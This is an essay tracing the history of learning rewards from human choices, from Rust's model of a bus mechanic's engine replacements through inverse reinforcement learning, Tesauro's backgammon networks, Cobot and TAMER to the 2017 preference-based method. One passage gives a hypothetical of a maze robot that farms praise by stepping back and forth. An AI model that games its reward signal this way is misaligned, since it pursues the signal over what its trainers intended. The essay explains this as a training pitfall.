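John Rust, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, avoided some of these difficulties by studying an expert at work. He argued that laboratory subjects have little at stake and little time to learn, whereas Harold Zurcher had maintained buses in Madison, Wisconsin, for more than twenty years. Every month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A replacement cost thousands of dollars, but an old engine needed more maintenance and could break down on the road. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records to infer how he weighed these costs.

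The records listed the monthly mileage and repairs of 162 buses between 1974 and 1985, and Rust used the 104 newest. McFadden's commuters could choose without thinking about later trips, but Zurcher's decision in one month changed the condition of the bus in every later month. Rust therefore combined McFadden's choice model with the Bellman equation.

The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The rewards for the two choices are

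keep: −c(x) + ε(keep)

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε(replace)

RC is the cost of a replacement, and c(x) is the monthly running cost, including lost goodwill when a bus breaks down. In Rust's main version, c(x) is 0.001θx, a straight line whose slope depends on an unknown θ.

If mileage alone mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher's replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Economists often handle such a mismatch by adding a random error to the decision. Rust thought this was inconsistent, because it would mean that Zurcher worked out the best policy and then departed from it at random. Rust instead assumed that Zurcher knew things missing from the records, for example that a driver had complained about a bus or that the workshop was full. The ε represents this information, which Zurcher takes into account when he decides.

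With a discount factor β, the value of a bus to Zurcher is

V(x,ε) = max over i of [ u(x,i) + ε(i) + β Σ P(y|x,i) V̄(y) ]

Here u is the reward without the noise, P(y|x,i) is the probability that next month's mileage is y, and V̄ is the value averaged over the noise. The earlier derivation supplies this average. The chance that every option falls below u was exp(−S e^(−u)), so the highest utility also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by ln S. If the noise has a mean of zero, the average of the maximum is exactly ln S, and

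V̄(x) = ln Σ_i exp[ u(x,i) + β Σ P(y|x,i) V̄(y) ]

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials has replaced the maximum. It is always a little higher than the maximum, because Zurcher can take advantage of whichever choice the hidden information favours that month. Two choices worth 5 each have a joint value of 5.69, while choices worth 5 and 0 have a joint value of 5.007. The probability of each choice follows McFadden's formula, with the expression in square brackets, which corresponds to Q(s,a) in Watkins's Q-learning, as the utility.

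An observer can use this equation to infer a reward from the owner's choices in the earlier dynamic programming example, where the machine earns 10 a week when good and 4 when worn. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no noise, the owner always repaired a worn machine. With Gumbel noise, the equation gives values of 54.8 for a good machine and 49.8 for a worn one, and the owner repairs a worn machine 63% of the time. An observer who knows everything except the 4 can try different figures. If a worn machine earned 3, the owner would repair it 84% of the time, and if it earned 5, only 30%. So if the owner made 63 repairs in 100 weeks when the machine was worn, the missing figure is about 4.

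Rust's procedure, the nested fixed point algorithm, automated this search. He first estimated the mileage probabilities from the odometer readings. Then, for each trial pair of RC and θ, an inner loop solved the equation for V̄ and computed the probability of every decision Zurcher made. An outer loop adjusted RC and θ until those decisions were as probable as possible. Each trial on some 16,000 monthly observations took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

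### What Rust found

| | Buses from 1979 to 1983 | Buses from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| Estimated RC | 11.73 | 10.08 |
| Estimated θ | 4.83 | 2.29 |

Rust could estimate RC and θ from choices only relative to the size of the noise, so he used the workshop's actual costs to convert them into dollars. For the newer buses, one unit is worth $9,499/11.73, or about $810. Monthly costs therefore rise by 0.00483 × $810, or about $3.90 (Rust prints $3.75), for every 5,000 miles. For the older buses, he found a rise of $1.70. Zurcher apparently thought that the newer engines' running costs rose more than twice as fast, which explains why he replaced them almost 58,000 miles earlier even though they cost more to replace.

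Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. With β at 0, the model describes a mechanic who considers only the current month's costs. Fitting this version to the newer buses requires a θ of 110, which implies that monthly costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. A β of 0.9999 fitted better, with a p-value of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the older ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All* (Ferrall, 2023) found a small error in how Rust coded the mileage, but correcting it barely changed these results.

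This evidence is moderate and depends on assuming that costs rise in a straight line. For the newer buses, modelling the mechanic as looking ahead improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 2.4 with a straight line and by 0.1 with a cubic curve. When Rust allowed any cost function, the improvement disappeared. He concluded that one can't infer the discount factor from choices without already knowing something about the form of the reward.

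Rust also couldn't determine the shape of the cost curve from the records, because few buses had run more than 300,000 miles on one engine. He therefore showed Zurcher several curves for the probability of replacement and asked him which best described his practice. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7% or 8% a month.

The model's most important simplification is that the hidden information in one month affects the next month only through mileage. Rust tested this assumption and rejected it for the newer buses but not for the older ones.

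### Inverse reinforcement learning

Rust described his problem as the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, which starts from an objective and derives the best policy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the same problem for artificial intelligence in 1998 and called it inverse reinforcement learning. One motive was that rewards are hard to write down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that even teaching a robot to insert a peg using camera images takes a complicated reward function. Inferring the reward from an expert's behaviour may be easier than writing it by hand.

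Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the expert always acts in the best possible way, without noise. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition from the Bellman equation. If the reward depends only on the state, a reward function fits the expert's behaviour when

Σ P(s′|s,a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

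for every state s and every action a. Here a* is the expert's action, and V is the value of following the expert under the reward function in question. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

Noise removes only part of the ambiguity. It rules out that Zurcher cared about nothing, since he would then have replaced half of all engines every month. But a second machine owner might get nothing from running a good machine, 4 from running a worn one and 9 from carrying out a repair. This owner seems to love repairs but behaves exactly like the first, repairing a worn machine 63% of the time. The first owner earns 10 from running a good machine, while the second earns it a week earlier, at the repair, where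 discounting makes it worth 9. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, for any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes the best policy. In the example, Φ is 10 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one.

If half of all repairs start to fail, and we ignore the noise for simplicity, the two owners should act differently. The first should stop repairing, since running a worn machine forever is worth 40 and repairing it whenever it is worn is worth only 31. The second, who gets 9 for every attempt, should keep repairing, which is worth 62. A system trained on the second owner's reward would imitate the first owner perfectly until repairs became unreliable. Rust ruled out such alternatives by assuming that a replacement costs the same at any mileage.

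In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for choices with this kind of noise, observing behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

The ambiguity may not matter if the goal is only to imitate the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. A learner that matches the expert's average total for every feature then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance but may never find the expert's reward function.

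Many policies can match the expert's totals. In 2008 Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Drew Bagnell and Anind Dey proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. If actions have predictable results, the probability of each path is proportional to exp(total reward of the path). This is McFadden's formula with whole paths as the options, and the same exponential form appears in direct preference optimisation, a recent method for training language models. Ziebart and his colleagues applied their method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the city for which McFadden had estimated his first travel models. For actions with uncertain results, a later version called maximum causal entropy leads to Rust's equation with the logarithm of a sum.

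Some of these influences are documented. McFadden credits Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, and Luce's model is one of the three main subjects of his 1976 survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis*. Rust cited McFadden, Howard and a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas on dynamic programming, but no work on artificial intelligence. The link from economics to inverse reinforcement learning is weaker. Russell has acknowledged that economists had worked on the problem since the late 1970s, but Ng and Russell's algorithms have no counterpart to the noise in Rust's model. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes Ziebart's method as building on Ng and Russell's, and Ziebart derived the exponential formula from entropy rather than random utility, so this looks like another independent route to the same formula.

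Inverse reinforcement learning and reward model training are closely related, since both infer a reward function from human behaviour. Yet Lambert and colleagues found that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning. They attribute this mainly to the way engineers arrived at a stable method.

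## Learning from an expert's comparisons: backgammon and the Towers of Hanoi, 1987 to 1995

In the late 1980s, some AI researchers trained programs on the choices of human experts, while others trained similar programs by temporal differences. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used both methods for backgammon, with nearly the same kind of neural network. His work is therefore an early direct comparison of learning from human preferences and learning from reward.

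Backgammon is a race between two players, who roll dice and move fifteen pieces each along a track of 24 points. A player can hit a lone opposing piece, which sends it back to the start, or line up pieces to block the opponent's way. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each one, so looking one more turn ahead multiplies the possibilities by about 400. Programs of the time therefore had to choose their moves mainly by judging the resulting positions.

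### Asking an expert for scores

Before he tried comparisons, Tesauro trained a network on numerical scores. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989) describe about 3,200 positions in which Tesauro, a strong player, rated moves from −100 to +100. They chose to rate moves rather than whole positions because people find it very difficult to give a position a numerical value. Tesauro could rate only the few moves in each position that he considered relevant, so they gave some of the unrated moves random scores, slightly negative on average, to show the network a wider range of moves.

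The network scored one move at a time, which caused mistakes that a human player would avoid. In one position the right move was to hit an enemy piece, but the network scored this move 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave 0.98 to a move that strengthened White's own side of the board. The second move would have been correct if no hit had been possible. A human player would reject it because the hit was available, but the network could not compare the two moves. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to add about 20 similar positions to the training data before it learned to score the hit higher.

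### A network with two mirrored halves

In 1988, Tesauro proposed in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* to stop asking experts for scores. Rating every alternative takes an expert a very long time, especially because training the network also requires examples of obviously bad moves. In many fields, experts also don't think in absolute scores. It is much easier to watch an expert work and record the available options and which one the expert picks.

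If the expert picks one of 20 moves, that choice gives 19 comparisons, each between the chosen move and a rejected one. The network receives the two resulting positions, a and b, and learns to output 1 if a is better and 0 if b is better. Tesauro presented each pair in both orders, so a single choice produced about 40 training examples. The older method used only three or four moves per position, and he had to rewrite parts of his simulator to make the new method fast enough.

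An ordinary network trained this way can contradict itself. It might prefer a to b when a is on the left and b to a when they change places, or it might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Tesauro ruled out both faults through the design of the network. It has two halves with identical weights, and each half looks at only one position and reduces it to a single number, f(a) or f(b). The output unit then adds one number and subtracts the other. With the logistic output unit that was standard at the time, and that Tesauro used in his later networks, the result is

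P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))))

Swapping the positions reverses the sign of the difference and turns P into 1 − P, so their order doesn't matter. The network's preferences can't form a cycle either, because f gives each position a number, and numbers can always be ranked. After training, the program needs only one half of the network to play. That half computes f for the position after each legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest value.

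### The same formula with a different loss

This is the formula of the Bradley-Terry model, but the two methods differ in other ways:

| | Bradley-Terry model | Comparison training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A separate number for each item | A number computed from the position, so new positions also get one |
| Output | The probability that a judge prefers A to B | A number between 0 and 1 that should match the expert's choice |
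| Data | Many comparisons, in which the weaker item sometimes wins | One expert's choice in each recorded position |
| Fitting | Maximum likelihood, which minimises −ln P | Backpropagation, which then usually minimised the squared error (1 − P)² |

The loss function, shown in the last row, affects how much the network changes when it ranks a pair of moves wrongly. If the expert chose a, the push to increase the difference f(a) − f(b) is 1 − P under maximum likelihood and P(1 − P)² under squared error (halved, as is usual). When the network rates the two moves equally, P is 0.5 and these are 0.5 and 0.125. When it gives the expert's move only a 0.02 probability of being better, they are 0.98 and 0.019. Under squared error, the comparisons that the network gets most badly wrong therefore have almost no effect on training. This gives some protection against slips by the expert, but it also makes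 the network slow to correct its own largest errors.

The same predictions minimize both losses when the network can fit the data freely. If a beats b in 73 of 100 comparisons, both losses are lowest at P = 0.73. They lead to different scores when the network is too simple to fit all the comparisons at once, as it surely was in backgammon.

Comparison training also splits a single choice into separate comparisons. In McFadden's model, the choice of one move from three equally good ones has a probability of 1/3. Comparison training treats that choice as two independent judgments, each with a probability of 1/2, which gives a combined probability of 1/4.

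Tesauro seems to have found the formula on his own. None of his seven references is to the psychologists, statisticians or economists who had used it, or to Samuel's work on book moves in checkers.

Tesauro argued that the mirrored design had another benefit. Because each half produces one number per position, he said, the network can evaluate the position itself, not just detect good moves. This would help with the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. The opponent must accept or forfeit the game, so both players need to know who is ahead and by how much.

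But the comparisons alone can't provide this. They determine only differences between scores, and Tesauro compared only positions that the same player could reach with the same roll. For example, none of White's moves can change how many pieces Black has already taken off the board. In a network with a single layer of weights, this number cancels out of every comparison on White's turn, so training on those comparisons never changes its weight. The resulting scores can rank White's moves correctly without showing whether White is winning.

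### What comparison training achieved

For training data, Tesauro recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, noting only his preferred move in each position. He left out positions in which the two sides had passed each other, since these are easy to play, and sorted the rest into five classes with a separate network for each. He set aside 200 positions from each class for testing and measured how often the network chose his move. Players "bear in" when they bring their last pieces into the final quarter of the track, and "bear off" when they take them off the board.

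| Class of position | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All others | 58% | 65% |

The last class was the largest and most difficult, and Tesauro called the gain there huge. With 200 test positions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the table alone is modest evidence. The difference in network size is more striking, since the network for this class had about 300 weights when trained on comparisons and 8,000 under the older method. The smaller network had no hidden units, and adding some didn't help, which Tesauro could not explain.

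The newer system also did better in actual games. It won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while the older system had won 59% of 500. Against Tesauro, it won 42% of 400 games, up from 35% of 100. The older system had made an atrocious blunder in about half its games, often for no reason he could find. The newer one made fewer blunders, and he could understand its mistakes.

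The improvement is probably real, but comparisons may not account for all of it. Tesauro had also stopped using random scores, which he thought might explain some of the drop in blunders, and had replaced an elaborate description of each move with a simple description of the final position.

His next program, Neurogammon, also learned from expert data, helped by some hand-made features such as the probability of being hit. In 1989 it won the backgammon tournament at the First Computer Olympiad in London. Tesauro's *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989) reports that it was the first learning program to win a tournament. According to Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon*, it won all five of its games, while the two closest of its five rivals won three each.

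### Payoff and preference in one program

The computer scientist Paul Utgoff was studying the same kind of data at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, where Barto worked. In 1987 he and Sharad Saxena published a method for learning a preference predicate, a test P(x, y) that is true if state x is better than state y. Utgoff and Clouse extended this work in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning* (1991). They thanked Sutton and Barto for comments, so researchers on preference and on reward were in direct contact.

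Utgoff and Clouse wanted to train an evaluation function, which gives each state a number so that a program can choose between states. They identified two sources of training information. One is future payoff, which temporal-difference methods learn to predict by passing information from later states back to earlier ones. The other is the choice an expert makes in a given state, as in Samuel's book moves, which shows how the alternatives available at that moment compare.

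They represented the evaluation function H as a weighted sum of features, H(x) = W·F(x), where F(x) is the list of feature values for state x and W is the list of weights. If the expert moves to state C when B was also available, then H(C) must be greater than H(B), and therefore

W·(F(C) − F(B)) > 0

The feature values are known, so this is a condition on the weights. Suppose there are two features, with values 3 and 1 in C and 1 and 2 in B. The differences are 2 and −1, so the condition is 2w1 − w2 > 0, which means the first weight must be more than half the second. Each choice by the expert adds several such inequalities, and the program looks for weights that satisfy them.

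Utgoff and Clouse pointed out that their learner uses only the difference between two lists of features, whereas Tesauro's network takes both positions as input. Without hidden units, however, the mirrored network also computes a weighted sum of the differences, which makes the contrast smaller. A more important departure from the Bradley-Terry model is that the inequalities contain no probabilities, so each one either holds or fails.

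They expected preferences to be easier to learn from than payoffs, since a program that only has to choose between states doesn't need their exact values. If three states are really 3, 5 and 6 moves from the goal, a program that scores them 1, 2 and 10 will still choose correctly. Infinitely many functions rank the states in the right order, and only one of them gives the true distances.

### The Towers of Hanoi

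To measure how much stronger the expert's information was, Utgoff and Clouse used a small puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks there are 3^n possible states, and the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 31 for five.

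The features were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the largest disk is on the goal peg and whether the smallest disk is on top of the middle one. H estimated the number of moves remaining, so a lower value was better here. All the programs used best-first search. They kept a list of states they had reached but not yet explored, and normally explored the one with the lowest H next.

T1 learned from temporal differences alone. After exploring a state, it took the lowest H among the next states, added 1 for the move to get a target, and shifted the explored state's H a tenth of the way towards that target. If the explored state's H was 5 and the lowest H among the next states was 6, the target was 7 and the new H was 5.2.

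S1 learned only from the preferences of an expert, which was another program that found the best move by brute force. During training, S1 queried the expert for which state on the list to explore, and treated that state as better than all the others. Lower scores were better, so when S1's scores contradicted a preference, it changed the weights until the expert's state scored exactly 1 lower than the rejected one.

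I1 combined T1 and S1. It made T1's correction at every step. When the size of the last temporal-difference error was more than 0.9, or nearly one move, it also consulted the expert and made S1's corrections. Otherwise it followed its own estimates. This was meant to give the expert a strong influence at first and less as the predictions improved.

Utgoff and Clouse trained each program until it could solve the puzzle in the fewest possible moves or its weights began to cycle.

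| | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: weight adjustments | 1,308 | 10,301 | no optimal solution |
| S1: weight adjustments | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| S1: questions to the expert | 7 | 30 | 31 |
| I1: weight adjustments | 35 | 131 | 409 |
| I1: questions to the expert | 6 | 14 | 24 |

T1 attempted the three-disk puzzle 107 times and the four-disk puzzle 496 times before it found the shortest solution. With five disks its weights cycled, and the trained program explored 56 states, compared with 32 for S1 and I1. T1 was trying to find weights that give the exact distance for every state, but no such weights exist for these features. No set of weights satisfies all the preferences either, but S1 found weights good enough to solve the puzzle.

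Counting weight adjustments slightly exaggerates the expert's advantage, because each of the expert's answers ranks one state above all the others on the list, while T1 had no expert to learn from. Even so, the drop from 10,301 adjustments to 9 is very large.

The evidence that I1 can do without its expert is weaker. With three disks, I1 made one fewer query to the expert than S1 did, and with five it made seven fewer. With four disks it made fewer than half as many, but mainly because S1 went through the puzzle twice and I1 only once. The puzzle was also a very easy test, because it had at most 243 states and the expert never made a mistake.

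Utgoff and Clouse hoped that the combination would also work with fallible human experts. The program could learn quickly from the expert at first, and temporal differences could later correct any errors it had picked up. But they saw that this might fail if the program's prediction error rose for a while as it moved away from the expert's view, because the rule would then call on the expert again and undo the improvement.

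The rule may have another weakness, because it measures whether successive predictions agree, not whether the program chooses well. A program with the consistent but useless scores that Samuel had feared would have small errors, so it would stop asking for help. This is less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where the goal always has a value of 0, which ties the predictions to a real result.

### TD-Gammon

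Tesauro meanwhile took the expert out of the training. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a network that learned backgammon by playing both sides of every game. For each roll, it estimated the chances of winning after every legal move and chose the one it rated best for the side whose turn it was. It learned by the TD(λ) rule, and its only reward was the result of each game. The network received only a description of the board, with no hand-made features.

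At first the network played at random, and a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Tesauro didn't expect much from this experiment and meant it as a baseline for more sensible ones. But within a few thousand games the network learned to hit enemy pieces, to avoid leaving its own exposed and to build safe points. The largest version, with 40 hidden units, trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation.

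Tesauro then compared the self-taught network with networks of the same design that he had trained by comparisons, using more than 15,000 positions marked with his own preferred moves. In matches of 10,000 games, the best self-taught network beat Gammontool 66.2% of the time, and the best expert-trained network beat it 59.4% of the time. When the two networks played each other, the self-taught one won 55% of the games. It also matched Neurogammon, which used both expert training and hand-made features.

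On a separate set of 500 test positions, however, the expert-trained networks matched Tesauro's choices more often than the self-taught ones did, even though they were worse at winning. Tesauro suggested that they had picked up his quiet, blocking style, which often leads to complicated positions, but couldn't play those positions well. The self-taught network tended to run and attack, and he thought it could handle the resulting positions because it had practised on them.

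The self-taught network also succeeded partly because a player only has to rank moves correctly. Its estimates of the chance of winning were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move is often only 1 point better than the next. Tesauro, citing Utgoff and Clouse, gave an example of why these errors need not matter. If move A wins with a probability of 0.846 and move B with 0.840, a network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the right one. The moves available on a given roll lead to similar positions, so the network makes similar errors on all of them, and these largely cancel when the moves are compared.

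In simple endgames, where Tesauro could calculate the exact chances, the network's predictions kept improving throughout training, but its choice of moves was best after some tens of thousands of games and then got slightly worse. Comparison training teaches the ranking of moves directly, so one might have expected it to do better here.

### Playing against masters

Tesauro next gave the self-taught network the hand-made features from Neurogammon and called the result TD-Gammon 1.0. Later versions trained for longer and looked ahead to the opponent's next roll. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports their results against some of the world's best players. The chapter *Applications and Case Studies* in Sutton and Barto's textbook also covers a later version and gives the number of training games. It gives 300,000 games for the original network too, whereas Tesauro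 gives 200,000.

| Version | Practice games | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | several top players | lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Bill Robertie | lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Neil Kazaros | won 6 points in 20 games |

These matches are short for a game with so much luck. Analysts get a more reliable measure of skill from rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice. *Applications and Case Studies* cites a later rollout analysis in which version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving the pieces.

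TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had opened a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", risking a lone piece on a valuable point in the hope of securing it next turn. In 1992 Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis, which rated a different opening higher. A few leading players tried that opening and did well in tournaments, and by 1995, Tesauro writes, slotting had almost vanished from top competition. A network trained on expert choices from the 1980s would have learned to slot, and more data from the same experts would only have strengthened that preference. In 1989 Tesauro and Sejnowski had written that a network that learns only from a teacher can at best equal that teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance.

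### How much credit temporal differences deserve

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, questioned whether temporal-difference learning was the main reason for this success. They used a similar network with 20 hidden units and a much cruder method. At each step they added random noise to the champion network's weights to make a challenger, then had the two play a few games. If the challenger won, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Their best networks won about 45% of their games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human expert preferences.

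Pollack and Blair thought that features of backgammon itself explained much of the learning. The dice force a program that plays itself to explore many kinds of position. A lucky roll can also reverse a game until quite late, so there is nearly always something to gain or lose from the next move. In chess, a program that plays itself can get stuck repeating a narrow style, and an early blunder can leave it nothing to learn from the rest of the game.

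Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, where he also tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval. They won 50.7% of their games with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. So with networks of about the same size, temporal differences did better than random changes by more than 10 percentage points, a large gap in backgammon. Still, Pollack and Blair had shown that self-play could make fair progress without temporal differences, and their explanation gives a reason to doubt that other games would be as easy to learn.

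### Human preferences as a teacher

TD-Gammon showed that a program can learn less well from expert preferences than from its own play when it can find out for itself what works. Backgammon is unusually well suited to this because the rules determine the winner, a computer can simulate the whole game, and practice takes only computing time. The self-taught network of 1992 was probably trained on more than ten million positions, hundreds of times as many as the expert-trained one. The experiment therefore compared a large supply of easily generated experience with a small supply of hard-to-get judgments, all from one strong player who was not among the world's best. It doesn't show which method learns more from the same number of positions, and in the Towers of Hanoi the expert's choices were far more useful per example.

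People also continued to contribute to TD-Gammon through its inputs, which from version 1.0 on included features that Tesauro had designed around the concepts of expert players. These features made it much stronger than the network given only the board position. Tesauro thought that combining expert examples with learning from results might do better than either alone, and cited Utgoff and Clouse's work as preliminary support.

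Tesauro could discover that agreeing with the expert was different from playing backgammon well because he could count wins. Thorndike's handwriting specimens have no such final score. If a network ranked two specimens differently from the judges, nobody could use a final result to check which ranking was right.

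## Rewards learned from human comparisons of behaviour, 2000 to 2017

Many tasks, such as handwriting, have no final score. Nobody has a formula for whether a remark in a chat room was welcome or a robot's backflip looked right, but people can judge these when they see them. So from about 2000, several groups of researchers used human judgments as the source of reward.

### Praise and punishment

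Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people talked in virtual rooms. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how they let users train it by reinforcement learning from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, bringing up sports or staying silent. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and a virtual hug or spanking counted as a weaker signal. The learning algorithm was a variant of the policy gradient method that Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour had published in 1999, and Singh worked on both projects.

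Cobot's users wanted different things, so Isbell and colleagues trained a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present. This also kept a few devoted trainers from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. It learned to match the preferences of users who clearly and consistently favoured some actions over others, even though its average reward fell, which would mean failure in most reinforcement learning experiments. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall partly to users becoming bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and partly to satisfied users who stopped giving feedback. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that rewards are fixed, and boredom violates that assumption. If satisfied users stop giving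 feedback, a lack of reward also no longer shows that an action was useless.

A human trainer's feedback also differs from an ordinary reward because the trainer looks ahead. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad place can punish the move at once, long before it leads to a loss. This feedback already accounts for later consequences, so it is closer to a value than to a reward, and a learner that adds it up over time can learn behaviour the trainer did not want. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 1 for each step towards the exit of a maze and −0.5 for each step back. If the exit is ten steps away, walking straight out earns 10. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back gains 0.5 with every pair of steps, so it earns more than 10 after 42 steps and can continue indefinitely.

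Knox and Stone (2009) avoided this problem with a method called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER fits a model to the trainer's signals and picks the action predicted to bring the most immediate praise. It doesn't add up future praise, so the robot in the maze would walk to the exit. It also allows for human reaction time by crediting each signal to what happened a fraction of a second earlier. In Tetris, TAMER cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that trained without a human. Knox and Stone found that people with no technical background could also train it.

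TAMER's model of the trainer resembles later reward models. But the trainer still has to grade consistently, which people find hard, as Tesauro had noticed when he scored backgammon moves.

### Comparing courses of action

Tesauro's answer had been to compare single moves. Around 2011 several groups began to compare longer stretches of behaviour instead.

In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. The desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm, so an expert can't easily say what reward each robot should get, and can't take a robot's place to demonstrate. The expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In their method, a robot tries out a policy, the expert ranks the attempt against earlier ones, and the program fits a score to the ranking. It then searches for a higher-scoring policy for the robot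 to try next.

To compute the score, the program sorts the readings of the robot's sensors and motors into typical states. It describes each attempt by μ, the list of fractions of time that the robot spent in each state, and gives every state a weight. If the expert prefers attempt i to attempt j, the weights w should satisfy

w·μ_i − w·μ_j ≥ 1

and the program pays a penalty for each violation. This is nearly the same inequality that Utgoff and Clouse had used for the Towers of Hanoi, with a margin of 1 instead of 0 and whole attempts instead of single states. In a simulated maze, the method reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. A version that relied on the expert's rankings alone, without a learned score to filter out unpromising policies, needed 140. A fixed rule stood in for the expert in this test, so it doesn't show how well the method copes with human inconsistency.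 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, then chose each new demonstration for how useful the expert's answer was likely to be, and found that a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small problems.

Comparisons are also useful because some goals are hard to put on one scale. Researchers had trained a program to choose chemotherapy doses for simulated patients, with a reward of −60 for a patient's death. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called this number arbitrary and compared the treatments directly. They ranked a treatment that the patient survived above one that the patient didn't. If the patient survived both, they ranked one higher only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size. When one treatment shrank the tumour more but made the patient sicker, they left the pair unranked. The Bradley-Terry model can't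 leave a pair unranked, because it gives every item a score.

The program made these comparisons itself, again without human judgements, by simulating what followed from each action. It then learned to rank the actions available in each state. Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on a version of the pole-balancing problem with up to 17 strengths of push. An older method learned from a state only if one push was clearly the best. This happened less often as the number of pushes grew, and the older method's success rate fell. The new method used every pair with a clear difference, including pairs of poor pushes, and its success rate hardly changed.

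A whole attempt can take a long time to watch. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), therefore showed the expert pairs of short runs that began in the same situation. They assumed that the expert has a target behaviour in mind and usually prefers the run closer to it. If d_i and d_j are the distances of the two runs from the target, the probability that the expert prefers run i is

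P = Φ((d_j − d_i)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how often the expert errs. This is essentially Thurstone's model, although Wilson and colleagues took it from a 2005 machine learning paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani.

They also studied how to choose the questions, again using a program in place of the expert to answer them. One rule drew two policies that both fitted the answers so far, and asked about a situation only if the two would behave differently in it. A slower rule estimated how much each possible answer would change the program's beliefs. On a task where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen by the slower rule worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of the four tasks, though, choosing the questions hardly helped.

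### The method of 2017

By then neural networks could learn Atari games from the screen image, but they needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play, too much for people to watch and judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge a tiny part of the play and trained a reward model on those judgments to score the rest. They said they followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues and asked for judgments in much the same way as Wilson and colleagues.

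Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
3. The program keeps retraining the reward model on the comparisons it has collected.

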